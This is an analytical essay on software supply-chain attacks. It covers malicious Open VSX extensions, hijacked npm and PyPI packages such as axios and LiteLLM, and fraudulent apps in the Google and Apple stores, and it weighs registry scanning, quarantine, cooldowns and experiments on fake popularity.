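Relying on popularity has also made the search worse for ordinary users. One person who searched for "roblox" in February 2026 got 38 results, five of them relevant. Staff replied in *Very poor extension search results* that the search favoured popular extensions too much. In *Add sorting by "relevance" to extension browser*, they agreed that sorting by relevance should be the default, as it is on Open VSX. Cursor could do that without bringing back the old weakness if it based relevance mainly on the text and gave no credit for a new date.

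### Checks before publication

Impostor extensions kept appearing after the summer of 2025. On 31 October a publisher called "juan-bianco" uploaded a harmless Solidity extension to Open VSX, then turned it into a remote-access tool with an update the next day. By then it had reached 14,000 downloads, The Hacker News (2025) reports. That is suspiciously high for a one-day-old extension, given that the established Solidity extension had little more than 60,000. In December, ThaiCERT's *GlassWorm Returns with Over 24 Malicious Extensions Targeting Developers* (2025) described fakes of well-known programming tools, including Flutter and React, on both Open VSX and Microsoft's marketplace, despite Microsoft's stricter vetting.

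In *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025), the Eclipse Foundation promised to scan extensions automatically at publication. But in January 2026 the registry still relied mainly on investigating reports after publication, according to *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* (Guindon, 2026). The October update also said that bots had inflated the 35,800 downloads reported for an earlier wave of GlassWorm, so the count overstated the number of people affected.

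Guindon described a system that would check uploads for imitations of existing extension or publisher names, known malicious patterns, and passwords or keys that developers had published by accident. It would hold suspicious uploads for review instead of publishing them, and people would still judge the difficult cases. The checks would run in February without blocking anything, so that staff could reduce false alarms, and enforcement would begin in March. On 3 March, Loungou (2026) announced in *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* that the registry had introduced the system.

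A check for imitated names would probably have stopped "juanbIanco". It might have missed "Solidity Language", because that name describes what the extension claims to do and its publisher's name didn't resemble anyone else's. The first phase also covered only new extensions, and Eclipse Foundation's *Short-Term Security Improvements for Open VSX* left scanning existing ones for later. None of the announcements gives the number of uploads blocked or missed.

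Mike Milinkovich, the Eclipse Foundation's executive director, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the registry's monthly downloads had grown from 300 million to 600 million in about three months, largely because of new AI code editors. Even a small failure rate could now affect many more people than in 2025.

In August 2026, researchers at Yeeth Security, the consultancy that had helped the Eclipse Foundation design the checks, reported another family of fakes on Open VSX under the name "Solidity Pro". According to Smith's *Solidity Pro VS Code Extensions Steal Wallets and API Keys*, early versions waited between 12 and 72 hours before contacting the attackers' server and looked for signs that they were running in a test environment, so a short automated scan might have found nothing wrong. The publishers mixed harmless versions with malicious ones, and later versions searched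 the computer directly for wallets, passwords and keys.

Smith does not say when the attackers uploaded each version, so some may predate enforcement. The name should still have been a warning, because WhiteCobra's plan from the previous year was titled "Operation Solidity Pro" and Koi had already listed a malicious extension called "solidity-pro". Open VSX has since stopped offering the two main fakes for download, but developers who installed them still have to remove their copies themselves.

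## npm and PyPI, where releases reach users before anyone checks them

A JavaScript programmer who wants axios, a popular library for making web requests, can type `npm install axios` without searching for it or looking at its listing. The installer also fetches any other packages that the requested package depends on. More than 170,000 packages depend on axios, according to The Stack, so many projects contain it even though their developers never chose it.

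Search position and download counts matter mainly when someone first picks a package. A malicious release of a popular package reaches more people mostly because more projects already use it. npm and pip, the standard Python installer, don't update packages in the background as Chrome updates extensions. But a project often accepts a range of versions, such as any 1.x release from 1.14.0 onwards, and a fresh install normally takes the newest one that fits. Companies' build servers run such installs all day, so they can pick up a release within minutes. A project can prevent this with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package it uses.

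Both registries have traditionally made releases installable immediately and dealt with malware afterwards. In July 2026, npm announced that it would scan releases before making them installable.

### New packages and hijacked ones

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some are typosquats, with names so close to those of well-known packages that a typing mistake can install the wrong one. In other cases the attackers send people the package's name and hope they install it, which few people usually do. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes a campaign that published eight malicious npm packages from August 2023 onwards. Together they were downloaded 40,000 times in about three years.

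Attackers can hijack an established package by stealing a maintainer's password or breaking into the system that publishes its releases. They then don't need to attract users, because the package already has them. In March 2026 attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of those versions in two and a half hours, about three times as many as the eight npm packages received in three years.

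Researchers at the data company Databricks examined roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Hijacked packages made up 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*. But the researchers used monthly download figures taken when they scanned each package, so the figures for hijacked packages presumably consist mostly of downloads of clean versions.

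In the LiteLLM case, malicious downloads came to about 0.16% of a normal month's total. If the same were true of every hijacked package in the study, a recorded share of exactly 99% would mean that hijacked packages accounted for only about 14% of malicious downloads, and a recorded share of 99.9% would mean about 61%. Hijacked packages clearly expose far more people per package, but the study does not establish that they account for nearly all the exposure.

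Some packages that attackers create themselves may also be exceptions. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports that indexed-btree had millions of recorded downloads. Attackers can inflate npm counts with a script, as they did on Open VSX, so this figure doesn't show that millions of people used the package.

### Two hours of chalk and debug

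Chalk, which colours terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages, are small JavaScript packages that a great many others use. In September 2025, debug had 357.6 million downloads a week and chalk almost 300 million, according to *Massive NPM Supply Chain Attack Targets Crypto Users* (jpmrblood, 2025). On 8 September, an attacker released malicious versions of both and of 16 other packages.

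The attack began with an email to Josh Junon, one of the maintainers. It came from an address at npmjs.help, which did not belong to npm, and told him to update his two-factor authentication before npm locked his account, according to Koi. He followed the instructions, which gave the attacker access. Breached.company gives the fullest timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | Junon receives the email |
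| 13:16 | The attacker publishes the first malicious versions |
| 13:21 | A scanner run by the security company Aikido detects unusual updates |
| 14:16 | Aikido's Charlie Eriksen warns the public |
| 15:15 | Junon confirms the attack and begins cleaning up |

The scanner took only five minutes, but nearly an hour passed before the public warning and nearly another before Junon's confirmation. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* reports that the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. Some may have stayed up longer. Harel's *npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) dates the first alerts on GitHub to about 15:20 and reports that the maintainers restored clean versions "within 2 hours", which could mean within two hours of those alerts.

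At their average rates, debug would have had about 4.3 million downloads in two hours (1.2% of a week) and chalk about 3.6 million. These are rough upper limits for the malicious versions, because projects with lock files would have kept fetching the old ones. The 18 packages together had billions of weekly downloads, but that total counts many installs more than once, since a single project often uses several of the packages. The malicious code redirected cryptocurrency transactions, so it would have done little on a machine that never handled any.

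### LiteLLM and axios

PyPI's report on LiteLLM gives a much better measure of exposure, because PyPI counted downloads of the malicious versions themselves. The attackers had used a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner, to get a token for publishing the package. Their code ran at installation and stole passwords and keys. The first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later.

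LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installs had no fixed version and took the latest release.

The axios attack of 31 March 2026 began when attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited the lead maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace. They then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. The software he installed in response gave them control of the computer and, with it, his npm account. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the post-mortem in which he describes this.

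The attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 about 40 minutes later. The second release reached projects that still used the older 0.x line, which would never have updated to 1.14.1 automatically. Both releases added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, whose installation script gave the attackers remote control of the computer, but had no malicious code of their own. When people opened issues on GitHub to report the problem, the attackers deleted them using the maintainer's account. At 01:38 another member of the project contacted npm directly, and npm removed both versions at 03:15.

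npm gave no count of the malicious downloads comparable to PyPI's. The widely repeated figure of 600,000 is an estimate by Joshua Wright of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, based on how long the versions were online, according to CyberScoop's *Attack on axios software developer tool threatens widespread compromises*.

| Package | Weekly downloads | Time available | Expected downloads of all versions in that time | Downloads of malicious versions |
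|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 15–20 million | 2 h 32 min | 230,000–300,000 | 119,000 (PyPI's count) |
| axios | 100 million | 2 h 54 min | 1.7 million | 600,000 (Wright's estimate) |
| debug | 357.6 million | About 2 h | 4.3 million | Up to 4.3 million |

For LiteLLM, the weekly figure was between 125 and 170 times the number of malicious downloads. Two things explain the gap. The attack lasted about 1.5% of a week, and roughly half the installs in that time took an older version:

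malicious downloads ≈ weekly downloads × (minutes available ÷ 10,080) × share of installs taking the newest version

Even this formula doesn't give a number of people, because a build server may download the same release dozens of times a day, while a company may download it once and copy it to hundreds of machines. The only confirmed infections in the axios case are a small subset. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress found at least 135 compromised systems among its own customers, the first 89 seconds after the release.

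Faster removal helps more here than with a browser extension, because package installs arrive at a fairly steady rate, while most extension users receive an update within the first day. If PyPI had blocked LiteLLM as soon as the first report arrived, there would have been about 62,000 malicious downloads instead of 119,000.

npm has also tried to reduce what a download can do. GitHub, which owns npm, announced that version 12 of the npm installer would stop running installation scripts unless the user approves them. This would have hindered the axios attack. The Databricks researchers found new or changed installation scripts in 78% of hijacked versions, against 4% of packages that attackers had created themselves. But attackers can put their code in the library instead, where it runs when a program uses the package, as happened with indexed-btree.

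### How quickly the registries act

PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 66% of them within 4 hours and 92% within 24 hours, and the slowest took 4 days (PyPI, 2025). These times start when somebody reports a package, so they leave out how long it was available before that. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that malicious releases of num2words were available for hours before the first report.

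PyPI has at times published both the time from a project's creation to its first report and the time PyPI's administrators then took to remove it. PyPI (2024) charted the two separately, and the total had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes. One removal took 6,000 minutes, more than four days, because the report arrived over the Fourth of July weekend.

Four hours is probably fast enough for a typosquat with few installs, but at the rate of the LiteLLM attack it would allow almost 190,000 malicious downloads. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI a day. PyPI has one full-time employee for safety and security, who works with volunteer administrators and outside researchers.

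Quarantine lets this small team act before it finishes investigating. Previously, an administrator's main option was to delete the whole project, which is very hard to undo, so it was a serious step to take on a suspicion. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that a quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, so nobody can easily install it, and its owner can't change it. Administrators can later restore or delete it. They quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised code and then fixed the problem.

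PyPI's quarantine originally applied to whole projects. This makes sense for a typosquat, which usually has a single release, but for an established package it also blocks the clean versions. PyPI accepted this drawback because established packages rarely needed quarantine at the time.

PyPI also planned to quarantine a project automatically after enough credible reports. One proposal required reports from two users, at least one of them an approved researcher. A system of this kind handled the attack on the telnyx package in March 2026, but quarantine still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after upload, over an hour longer than for LiteLLM. The first report came after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and the system acted nearly two hours later, presumably because it needed further reports. Automation saves time when no administrator is awake, but only if several people report the problem quickly.

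GitHub does not appear to publish removal times for npm. In April 2026 GitHub wrote that it scanned every package version and that hundreds of packages published each day contained malicious code. A person confirmed each detection before GitHub acted, because wrongly blocking even 1% of releases would disrupt hundreds of honest developers every day.

Three months later, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would scan packages before anyone could install them. The scan typically adds about five minutes, after which npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In the axios attack, automated scanners flagged plain-crypto-js as malware at 00:05, 16 minutes before the first malicious axios release, according to TrendAI. npm did not remove it until 03:29. If npm had blocked it when it was flagged, the axios release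 would have had no malware to install.

It is much less clear how many attacks the new check stops. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but notes that GitHub gave no detection rate, false-alarm rate or start date. The article predicts that a five-minute scan will catch known patterns but miss attacks that begin with a clean version or wait before acting. It also argues that npm has only moved its existing scanner earlier. That is an inference, and even if it is right, the same scanner would protect more people by running before release.

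On 4 August 2026, a week after the new check was announced, an attacker put malware into keyv, a data storage package, and eight related packages, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack*. The next day, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reported self-spreading malware in more than 400 packages. Either the check missed these releases or npm had not yet switched it on for them.

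### Waiting before installing

Users can protect themselves with a cooldown, a rule not to install any version until it has been public for a set number of days. William Woodruff, who has worked on several of PyPI's security features, argued for cooldowns in November 2025. In eight of the ten attacks he examined, the malicious version had been available for less than a week, so a seven-day cooldown would have stopped most of them. The sample is small and includes only attacks that were caught. Still, a one-day cooldown would have stopped every hijack in this section that has a known removal time.

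Most of the major installers now support cooldowns. Among JavaScript tools, Bun added support in October 2025, Deno in December and npm in February 2026 (Willison, 2026). In Python, the installer uv has accepted a relative delay such as "three days" since December 2025. pip accepted only a fixed date until April 2026, when it added relative delays too. The setting covers indirect dependencies only if the installer applies it to everything it fetches, and in most tools the user has to turn it on.

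GitHub has gone further with Dependabot, a service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a version is at least three days old before proposing it. This will probably protect more projects than an optional setting, because many developers never look for one. Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately. Delaying those too would leave projects with known flaws for longer, and PyPI advises anyone who uses a cooldown to check separately for urgent fixes.

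Cooldowns do little against malware that nobody finds. If a typosquat stays in the registry for a year, a three-day wait only postpones the infection.

### The free-rider objection

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that when a few people wait before installing a new version, those who install it immediately serve as their unpaid testers. The early installers get hacked, others notice, and the registry removes the package before the cooldown ends. Paterson considers this unfair and doubts that it could work as a rule for everyone. If nobody installed a new version for a week, the attack might just come to light a week later.

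Defenders of cooldowns reply that the delay mainly gives time to scanners and researchers, who examine new releases whether or not anyone else installs them. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) adds that a cooldown keeps working when attackers find new ways to disguise their code, because it doesn't depend on recognising anything. That is true of the delay itself, but someone still has to recognise the malware before the delay ends.

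The cases give this reply only partial support.

| Package | Earliest known detection or report | Time after malicious release |
|---|---|---|
| axios | Scanners flagged its malicious dependency | 16 minutes before |
| chalk and debug | Aikido's scanner | 5 minutes |
| LiteLLM | First report to PyPI | 1 h 19 min |
| is | Developers reported it on GitHub | 1 h 30 min |
| telnyx | First report to PyPI | 1 h 45 min |

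Scanners found the axios and chalk attacks before there could have been many victims, and they didn't need anyone to be hacked first. Several companies say they detected the axios attack early. Koi says its software flagged both releases within minutes, and Sharma (2026), in *Behind the Scenes*, says StepSecurity's tools found the attack before anyone had disclosed it. These companies have an interest in saying so because they sell detection, but it would be surprising if all of them were wrong.

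The attack on "is", a small JavaScript package, fits Paterson's account better. Developers noticed unexpected network traffic or files that did not match their published checksums, according to Endor Labs. Unexpected traffic suggests that the malicious code was already running on somebody's machine, so with a universal cooldown the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer. The maintainer confirmed the problem four and a half hours after the first reports, and npm removed the malicious versions eight and a half hours after their release.

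The two PyPI attacks are harder to classify. For LiteLLM, PyPI credits 13 reports from "concerned users" without saying how many of those users had installed the malicious version. For telnyx, PyPI credits its trusted reporters, who are mostly researchers, but does not say how they found the attack.

Cooldowns would therefore probably still work if everyone used them, although less well than they do now. Scanners would catch many attacks as quickly as before, but cooldowns would protect less against attacks that look harmless in the code and can be detected only in use. Attackers could also program malware to stay inactive for longer than the usual cooldown, but that would hide it from early users just as well as from those who wait.

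Paterson is right that early installers are harmed. In the axios case, though, they were infected because npm allowed installs while other people already had evidence of an attack. Scanners did not find the malware through those infections. One reply in the forum discussion *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* describes a hypothetical registry that shows each new release only to scanners until they have cleared it, which would give early installers the same protection as everyone else.

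## Popularity charts and review in the Google and Apple app stores

Google Play and Apple's App Store review every app before anyone can install it, and npm announced in 2026 that it would do the same for code packages. Rankings in the two app stores can therefore promote a malicious or fraudulent app only if review misses it. Google's and Apple's annual figures include no estimate of how many such apps get through review, but some have reached the top of charts and search results.

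### What review stops

Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 (23%), according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The number of rejections is a poor measure of malware. Developers can submit the same app several times, and Apple later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. The most common ground for rejection was performance, with about 1.35 million cases, compared with 151,000 for safety.

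Google (2026) reports that it kept over 1.75 million apps that broke its rules off Google Play in 2025. It doesn't say how many apps were submitted, so its rejection rate can't be compared with Apple's. Google had blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*, which takes the decline as a sign that fewer malicious apps are being submitted. The decline could also mean that Google is catching fewer, or that its newer checks before submission lead developers to fix problems earlier. Apple's rejections rose over the same period, from 1.9 million, according to heise online's *Apple on App Store fraud numbers*, but so did submissions.

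Both companies keep checking apps after publication. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each app and repeats checks later. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for what it calls "bait-and-switch". These apps passed review as puzzles or calculators, for example, and their developers then changed them to commit financial fraud. Apple does not say how long the apps had been available or how many people had installed them, both of which are needed to judge the harm.

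Updates matter here as much as they do for browser extensions. In an average week, the App Store delivers 46.6 billion automatic updates and 930 million downloads (not counting repeat downloads), or about 50 updates per download. Apple also reviews updates and rejected nearly 800,000 in 2025.

### How people find apps

Both stores publish charts, such as the top free apps in a category, and have editors who pick apps to feature. Nothing suggests that editors picked any of the malicious or fraudulent apps described below. Most of the evidence concerns charts, search, and the sponsored places that Google Play sells in its search results.

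Google keeps its ranking formula secret. *Understanding Incentivized Mobile App Installs on Google Play Store* (Farooqi, Feal and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google's charts take account of how much people use an app. A burst of installs may therefore not be enough to enter a chart. Google Play shows an app's installs as a minimum, such as "50,000+". The App Store shows no install count, so it is harder for outsiders to estimate how far a malicious iPhone app has spread.

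In an average week, about 464 million accounts search the App Store, and only about 164,000 of its 2.2 million apps appear in the top ten results of at least 1,000 searches. Good search positions are therefore scarce, and Carare's older study of bestseller rank suggests that high chart positions are valuable too.

Apple can limit an app's visibility without removing it. In 2025 it kept nearly 7,800 deceptive apps out of search results and another 11,500 off the charts. This could reduce new installs while staff investigate. Apple does not say how many of these apps it later removed. It also blocked nearly 195 million fraudulent ratings and reviews, about 15% of all it processed.

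### Why the official store supplies most unwanted apps

A store with good defences can still be the largest source of bad apps if nearly everyone uses it. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) analyses logs from June to September 2019, taken from about 12 million Android devices running a security company's software. It classes a file as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the category includes both malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising.

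The researchers could reliably identify which program had installed the app for 413 million installs. Google Play delivered 87.2% of these installs and 67.5% of the unwanted ones, while alternative app stores delivered 5.7% of the installs and 10.4% of the unwanted ones. The table applies these shares to a hypothetical 100,000 installs, of which 1,000 are unwanted.

| Source | All installs | Unwanted installs | Unwanted share |
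|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87,200 | 675 | 0.8% |
| Alternative app stores | 5,700 | 104 | 1.8% |
| Everything else | 7,100 | 221 | 3.1% |

Google Play has the lowest rate of unwanted installs in the table but still supplies two-thirds of them, because it accounts for such a large share of all installs. The other sources together were about 3.3 times as risky per install, and would have had to be at least 6.8 times as risky to supply at least half of the unwanted installs.

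Kotzias and colleagues emphasise that 0.6% of files from Google Play and 3.2% of files from alternative stores were unwanted, a fivefold gap. But these rates count each distinct file once, whether it is on ten phones or a million. Counted by installs, the gap is only about 2.4 times. Relative to other files in the same store, unwanted files were evidently more popular on Google Play than in the alternative stores. Ranking may be part of the reason. Developers may also have put many slightly different versions of the same unwanted app into the alternative stores, which would add files without adding many installs.

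The true rates were probably higher everywhere, because the researchers had antivirus reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless. The sample also has relatively few devices from China, where Google Play is restricted and alternative stores are popular. The logs don't record whether someone found an app through a chart, a search or a link, so the researchers couldn't use them to measure how much ranking contributed.

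### Fake reviews on malicious apps

In June 2017 Google updated its rules on paid-for ratings, reviews and installs, forbidding developers from manipulating an app's placement in the store (Nagayama and Woodward, 2017, *Google Play's policy on incentivized ratings, reviews, and installs*). Some makers of malicious apps had probably been doing this for years.

*FairPlay* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2017) collected data on 87,223 newly released Google Play apps in 2014 and 2015. The researchers trained software to tell apart 201 apps with reviews from known sellers of fake reviews and 200 apps from reputable developers. One sign of fraud was a group of people who reviewed an app within days of each other and had reviewed many of the same other apps. In one group of 37, every pair had reviewed at least 115 of the same apps.

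The researchers then ran the software on 212 apps that at least three antivirus tools had flagged as malicious. It classed 61%, 72% or 76% of them as fraudulently promoted, depending on the algorithm. The paper's abstract gives 75%, close to the highest of these. The software inferred the fraud from patterns in the data, and nobody observed the developers buying anything.

The algorithm behind the 72% figure also flagged 23% of 1,600 apps picked at random from eight categories, so it flagged malicious apps about three times as often as ordinary ones. Fraud may not explain all of that difference. The reputable apps in the training data came from developers such as large media companies, so the software could have learned to treat any obscure app with unhappy users as a fraud. The study also did not test whether fake reviews improved an app's rank or brought it more users.

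### Whether paid installs lift an app into the charts

Some advertising platforms pay people small sums to install apps. Apple bans this, while Google allows it unless the aim is to manipulate the store's figures. To see whether Google would notice, Farooqi and colleagues published a simple voice memo app and ordered 500 installs from each of three platforms. They received 1,679 installs, and the app's public install count rose from 0 to more than 1,000.

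Most of these users had no interest in the app. Fewer than half pressed the record button, and only seven did so a day after installing. The app got no installs from search or charts during the campaigns, so the rising count did not attract anyone in that time. But two of the three campaigns finished within two hours, which is too short to show much about longer-term effects.

The researchers also followed 922 apps that other developers were advertising on seven platforms between March and June 2019, and compared them with 300 apps that were not being advertised there. Only some of the platforms vetted their advertisers.

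| Apps | Public install count rose | Entered a top chart |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised on vetted platforms | 12% | 7.5% |
| Advertised on unvetted platforms | 16% | 2.5% |
| Comparison group | 2% | 3.1% |

The chart figures leave out apps that were already in a chart at the start. The difference between vetted platforms and the comparison group is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the difference for unvetted platforms is not (p = 0.64). This would make sense if greater use of an app raises its place in Google's charts. Advertisers on unvetted platforms mostly paid people just to install and open an app, and these offers paid about six cents on average. Advertisers on vetted platforms more often paid people to register, reach a certain level in a game or buy something. The game World on Fire entered the top-grossing chart a few days after its developer began paying people to make purchases.

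This is only a correlation. Apps on the vetted platforms were typically about two years old with at least 500,000 installs, and their developers may have been advertising elsewhere at the same time. Even if the payments caused the whole difference, fewer than one in ten of these apps entered a chart. The study did not look specifically at malicious apps.

A developer could easily inflate an install count. At six cents each, 100,000 installs would have cost about $6,000. Farooqi and colleagues saw install counts fall for only 2% of apps on unvetted platforms and none on vetted ones. A fall may mean that Google had removed paid installs. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also describes enforcement as lax.

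### A file reader near the top of a chart

In 2025 an app called "Document Viewer – File Reader" became one of the most popular free tools on Google Play in the United States while it was spreading Anatsa, a program that steals from bank accounts. Its developer's name, "Hybrid Cars Simulator, Drift & Racing", suggested racing games rather than office software. The dates come from ThreatFabric's *Anatsa Targets North America; Uses Proven Mobile Campaign Process* (2025), The Hacker News' *Anatsa Android Banking Trojan* (2025) and, for the app's removal, Secure Blink.

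| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The developer publishes a working file reader |
| 24 June | Distribution of the malicious version begins |
| 29 June | The app is fourth in the "Top Free – Tools" chart |
| 30 June | Distribution of the malicious version ends |
| 1 July | Google removes the app |

The operators release a useful app each time, wait until it has thousands of users and then add code that downloads Anatsa as a separate program. In this campaign they presented Anatsa as a "PDF Update". When a victim opened a banking app, Anatsa could cover it with a notice about scheduled maintenance, which discouraged the victim from calling the bank.

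The date of the chart position is the best evidence that ranking mattered. The app was fourth five days after it turned malicious, so Google Play was showing a malicious app prominently to new users. Nobody has shown how prominent most of the browser extensions with badges were after their malicious updates.

The number of people who installed the app because of the chart is much harder to estimate. ThreatFabric reports over 50,000 downloads, and The Hacker News cites an estimate of about 90,000 from the analytics company Sensor Tower. The two are compatible, since the first is Google Play's figure, which is a minimum. But both include people who installed the app before 24 June, some of whom may have deleted it before the update.

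If the app had gained its 90,000 users at a steady rate over the 55 days it was available, only about 11,500 would have arrived in the last week, and most victims would have received the malware through an update. If the app grew quickly as it climbed the chart, most of its users could have arrived in that last week. A chart based on recent activity makes rapid late growth more likely, but this can't be confirmed without daily figures. Even daily figures would not show whether the chart brought in the new users or merely reflected an advertising campaign.

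Google could probably estimate how much of malicious apps' exposure came from ranking. Farooqi and colleagues could see in its developer console whether their own app was getting installs from search and charts. If Google published the same breakdown for malicious apps it had removed, along with the date of each bad update, others could make the estimate too.

Removal took about a week, if Secure Blink's removal date is right. That was faster than for some of the browser extensions, which stayed in their stores for months after turning malicious. But the operators still had time to complete the campaign as planned, because their distribution window closed the day before the removal.

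### Fake wallets at the top of App Store searches

In March 2026 Kaspersky noticed fake cryptocurrency wallets at the top of search results in the Chinese App Store. In April it reported 26 of them, imitating MetaMask, Ledger, Trust Wallet and other well-known products. The apps opened web pages that looked like the App Store and offered altered versions of the wallets. Those versions stole the recovery phrases that give access to a person's money. Kaspersky (2026) says the campaign began in autumn 2025 or earlier.

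The attackers probably had little competition for these places. Many official wallets are unavailable in the Chinese store because of local restrictions, so somebody searching for one by name might find only imitations. Apple's ranking could therefore have worked as intended and still put a fake first. When the real app is missing, returning no results would be safer than returning the closest match.

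Reviewers may have missed the apps partly because the theft happened outside them. A reviewer would have seen an app that opened a web page, and the attackers could change that page at any time. The ShadyPanda extensions similarly downloaded their worst code after installation.

CyberInsider reports that Apple removed some of the apps after learning of the findings. The campaign had run for roughly half a year by then, but individual apps may have been in the store for much less time. Researchers saw the fakes at the top of the search results, and SecurityWeek's *Dozens of Malicious Crypto Apps Land in Apple App Store* likewise says they appeared frequently. The evidence that search position mattered is still incomplete, because these observations don't show how many people tapped on the apps or lost money.

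### Fake Chrome and WhatsApp apps with sponsored places

On Google Play, some developers of fake apps seem to have bought their position in search results. One developer uploaded a game called "Ball Bounce" on 22 August 2026 and changed its name and icon to those of Google Chrome on 30 September, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Yikes*. A screenshot showed it as a sponsored result above the real Chrome. Google had removed it by 14 October, by which time it had more than 100,000 downloads.

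In this case Google let through both a misleading app and an advertisement for it. The advertisement gave the app a prominent position that did not depend on good ratings or many existing users. A Reddit commenter who looked at the app found only a chat program with canned replies. The app was clearly deceptive, but there is no evidence that it stole anything.

Gangwar's suggestion that the app fooled people at least 100,000 times is too strong, because the download total is cumulative, as Ofonagoro (2026) notes in *Google Play Removes Chrome Impersonator With 100K+ Downloads*. It includes anyone who installed Ball Bounce during the 39 days before it changed its name. Some of the installs may also have been paid for. Chrome comes with most Android phones, so it would be slightly surprising if 100,000 people had searched for it in two weeks and picked the wrong app.

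A fake WhatsApp that appeared in September 2026 did even better, with over 500,000 downloads by 16 October, when it was still available (Kerns, 2026, *After Chrome, we now have a WhatsApp dupe on the Play Store*). That is an average of at least 11,000 a day. Its internal name included "DeadPixelTriPulse", which suggests that it too may have started as something else. The developer had apparently listed it under Early Access, a Google Play programme for unfinished apps that turns off public reviews, so people who realised it was fake couldn't warn others on the listing.

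Some users saw this app as a sponsored result when they searched for WhatsApp, but Kerns did not and found the real app at the top. Nobody has reported how many of the 500,000 downloads came from the advertisement. At the 2019 price of six cents per download, faking all of them would have cost about $30,000. I would guess that many were real, because that is a lot to spend on inflating a download count, but we can't tell from the count alone.

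A campaign can also reach many people without any single app becoming popular. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) identified more than 1,900 apps on over 500,000 devices, an average of about 260 devices per app if each device had only one. Popularity charts probably contributed little, although some of the apps may have ranked well in searches for less common phrases.

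## Randomised tests of fake stars and fake downloads

Outsiders cannot tell whether the high download count of the fake WhatsApp app from September 2026 attracted more users, because people might have installed it whatever number they saw. Researchers can test for such an effect by picking items at random, faking the popularity of only those items, and comparing them with the rest. Shen and colleagues did this twice with Python packages in 2023 and published the results in May 2026. Their results are the strongest evidence that faked popularity does not easily draw installs.

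Randomisation matters because popular packages differ from unpopular ones in many other ways. In ordinary download records, Shen and colleagues found that earlier downloads helped to predict later ones for 69% of the 6,620 packages they could test. Popularity may have attracted more users, but a mention in a widely read tutorial could produce the same pattern by bringing in users over several weeks. If researchers assign fake popularity at random, such mentions should be about equally common among the packages that receive it and those that don't.

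### Stars for 100 new packages

GitHub hosts software projects in folders called repositories, which users can "star" to bookmark them or show approval. It displays each repository's star total prominently. The first experiment covered 622 packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub repository. In May, 20 GitHub users, including the researchers, starred 100 of these repositories, chosen at random. For 25 of the 100, the researchers also bought 50 stars each from an online shop. The median package gained 20 stars without the purchase and 69 with it, while the median package outside the chosen 100 gained none.

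The researchers then followed downloads until the end of October. They compared medians (the download count of the middle package in each group), because a few very popular packages can distort an average. On 20 July, the median untouched package had 53 downloads. The median was 9 higher for packages with 20 extra stars and 8 higher for those with 69, differences that chance could easily produce. Neither group's downloads grew detectably faster than those of the untouched packages, and the fake stars did not attract real ones.

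This experiment was too small to rule out an effect useful to an attacker. The 95% confidence interval for the packages with 69 extra stars ran from 39 fewer downloads to 55 more, so the stars could have doubled the median number of downloads. For 20 extra stars, the upper end was 32 more downloads, an increase of 60%.

The stars could also influence only people who visited the repository, and someone who already knows a package's name can install it without opening GitHub. The result could therefore mean either that people ignored the stars or that hardly anyone saw them.

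### A hundred scripted downloads each

The second experiment was much larger. Shen and colleagues took a random sample of PyPI packages and kept the 23,965 that people had downloaded at least five times. They randomly assigned 4,823 of these to receive fake downloads, and a script downloaded each one 100 times between 3 and 8 June 2023. The other 19,142 received none.

The fake downloads themselves put the first group ahead. The researchers wanted to know whether the gap would then widen, as it should if a higher count attracts more users.

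| Date in 2023 | Median downloads, no fakes | Extra downloads at the median, with fakes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 81 | 75 | 69 to 81 |
| 8 August | 104 | 74 | 66 to 82 |
| 8 September | 131 | 72 | 62 to 82 |
| 8 October | 154 | 74 | 62 to 86 |

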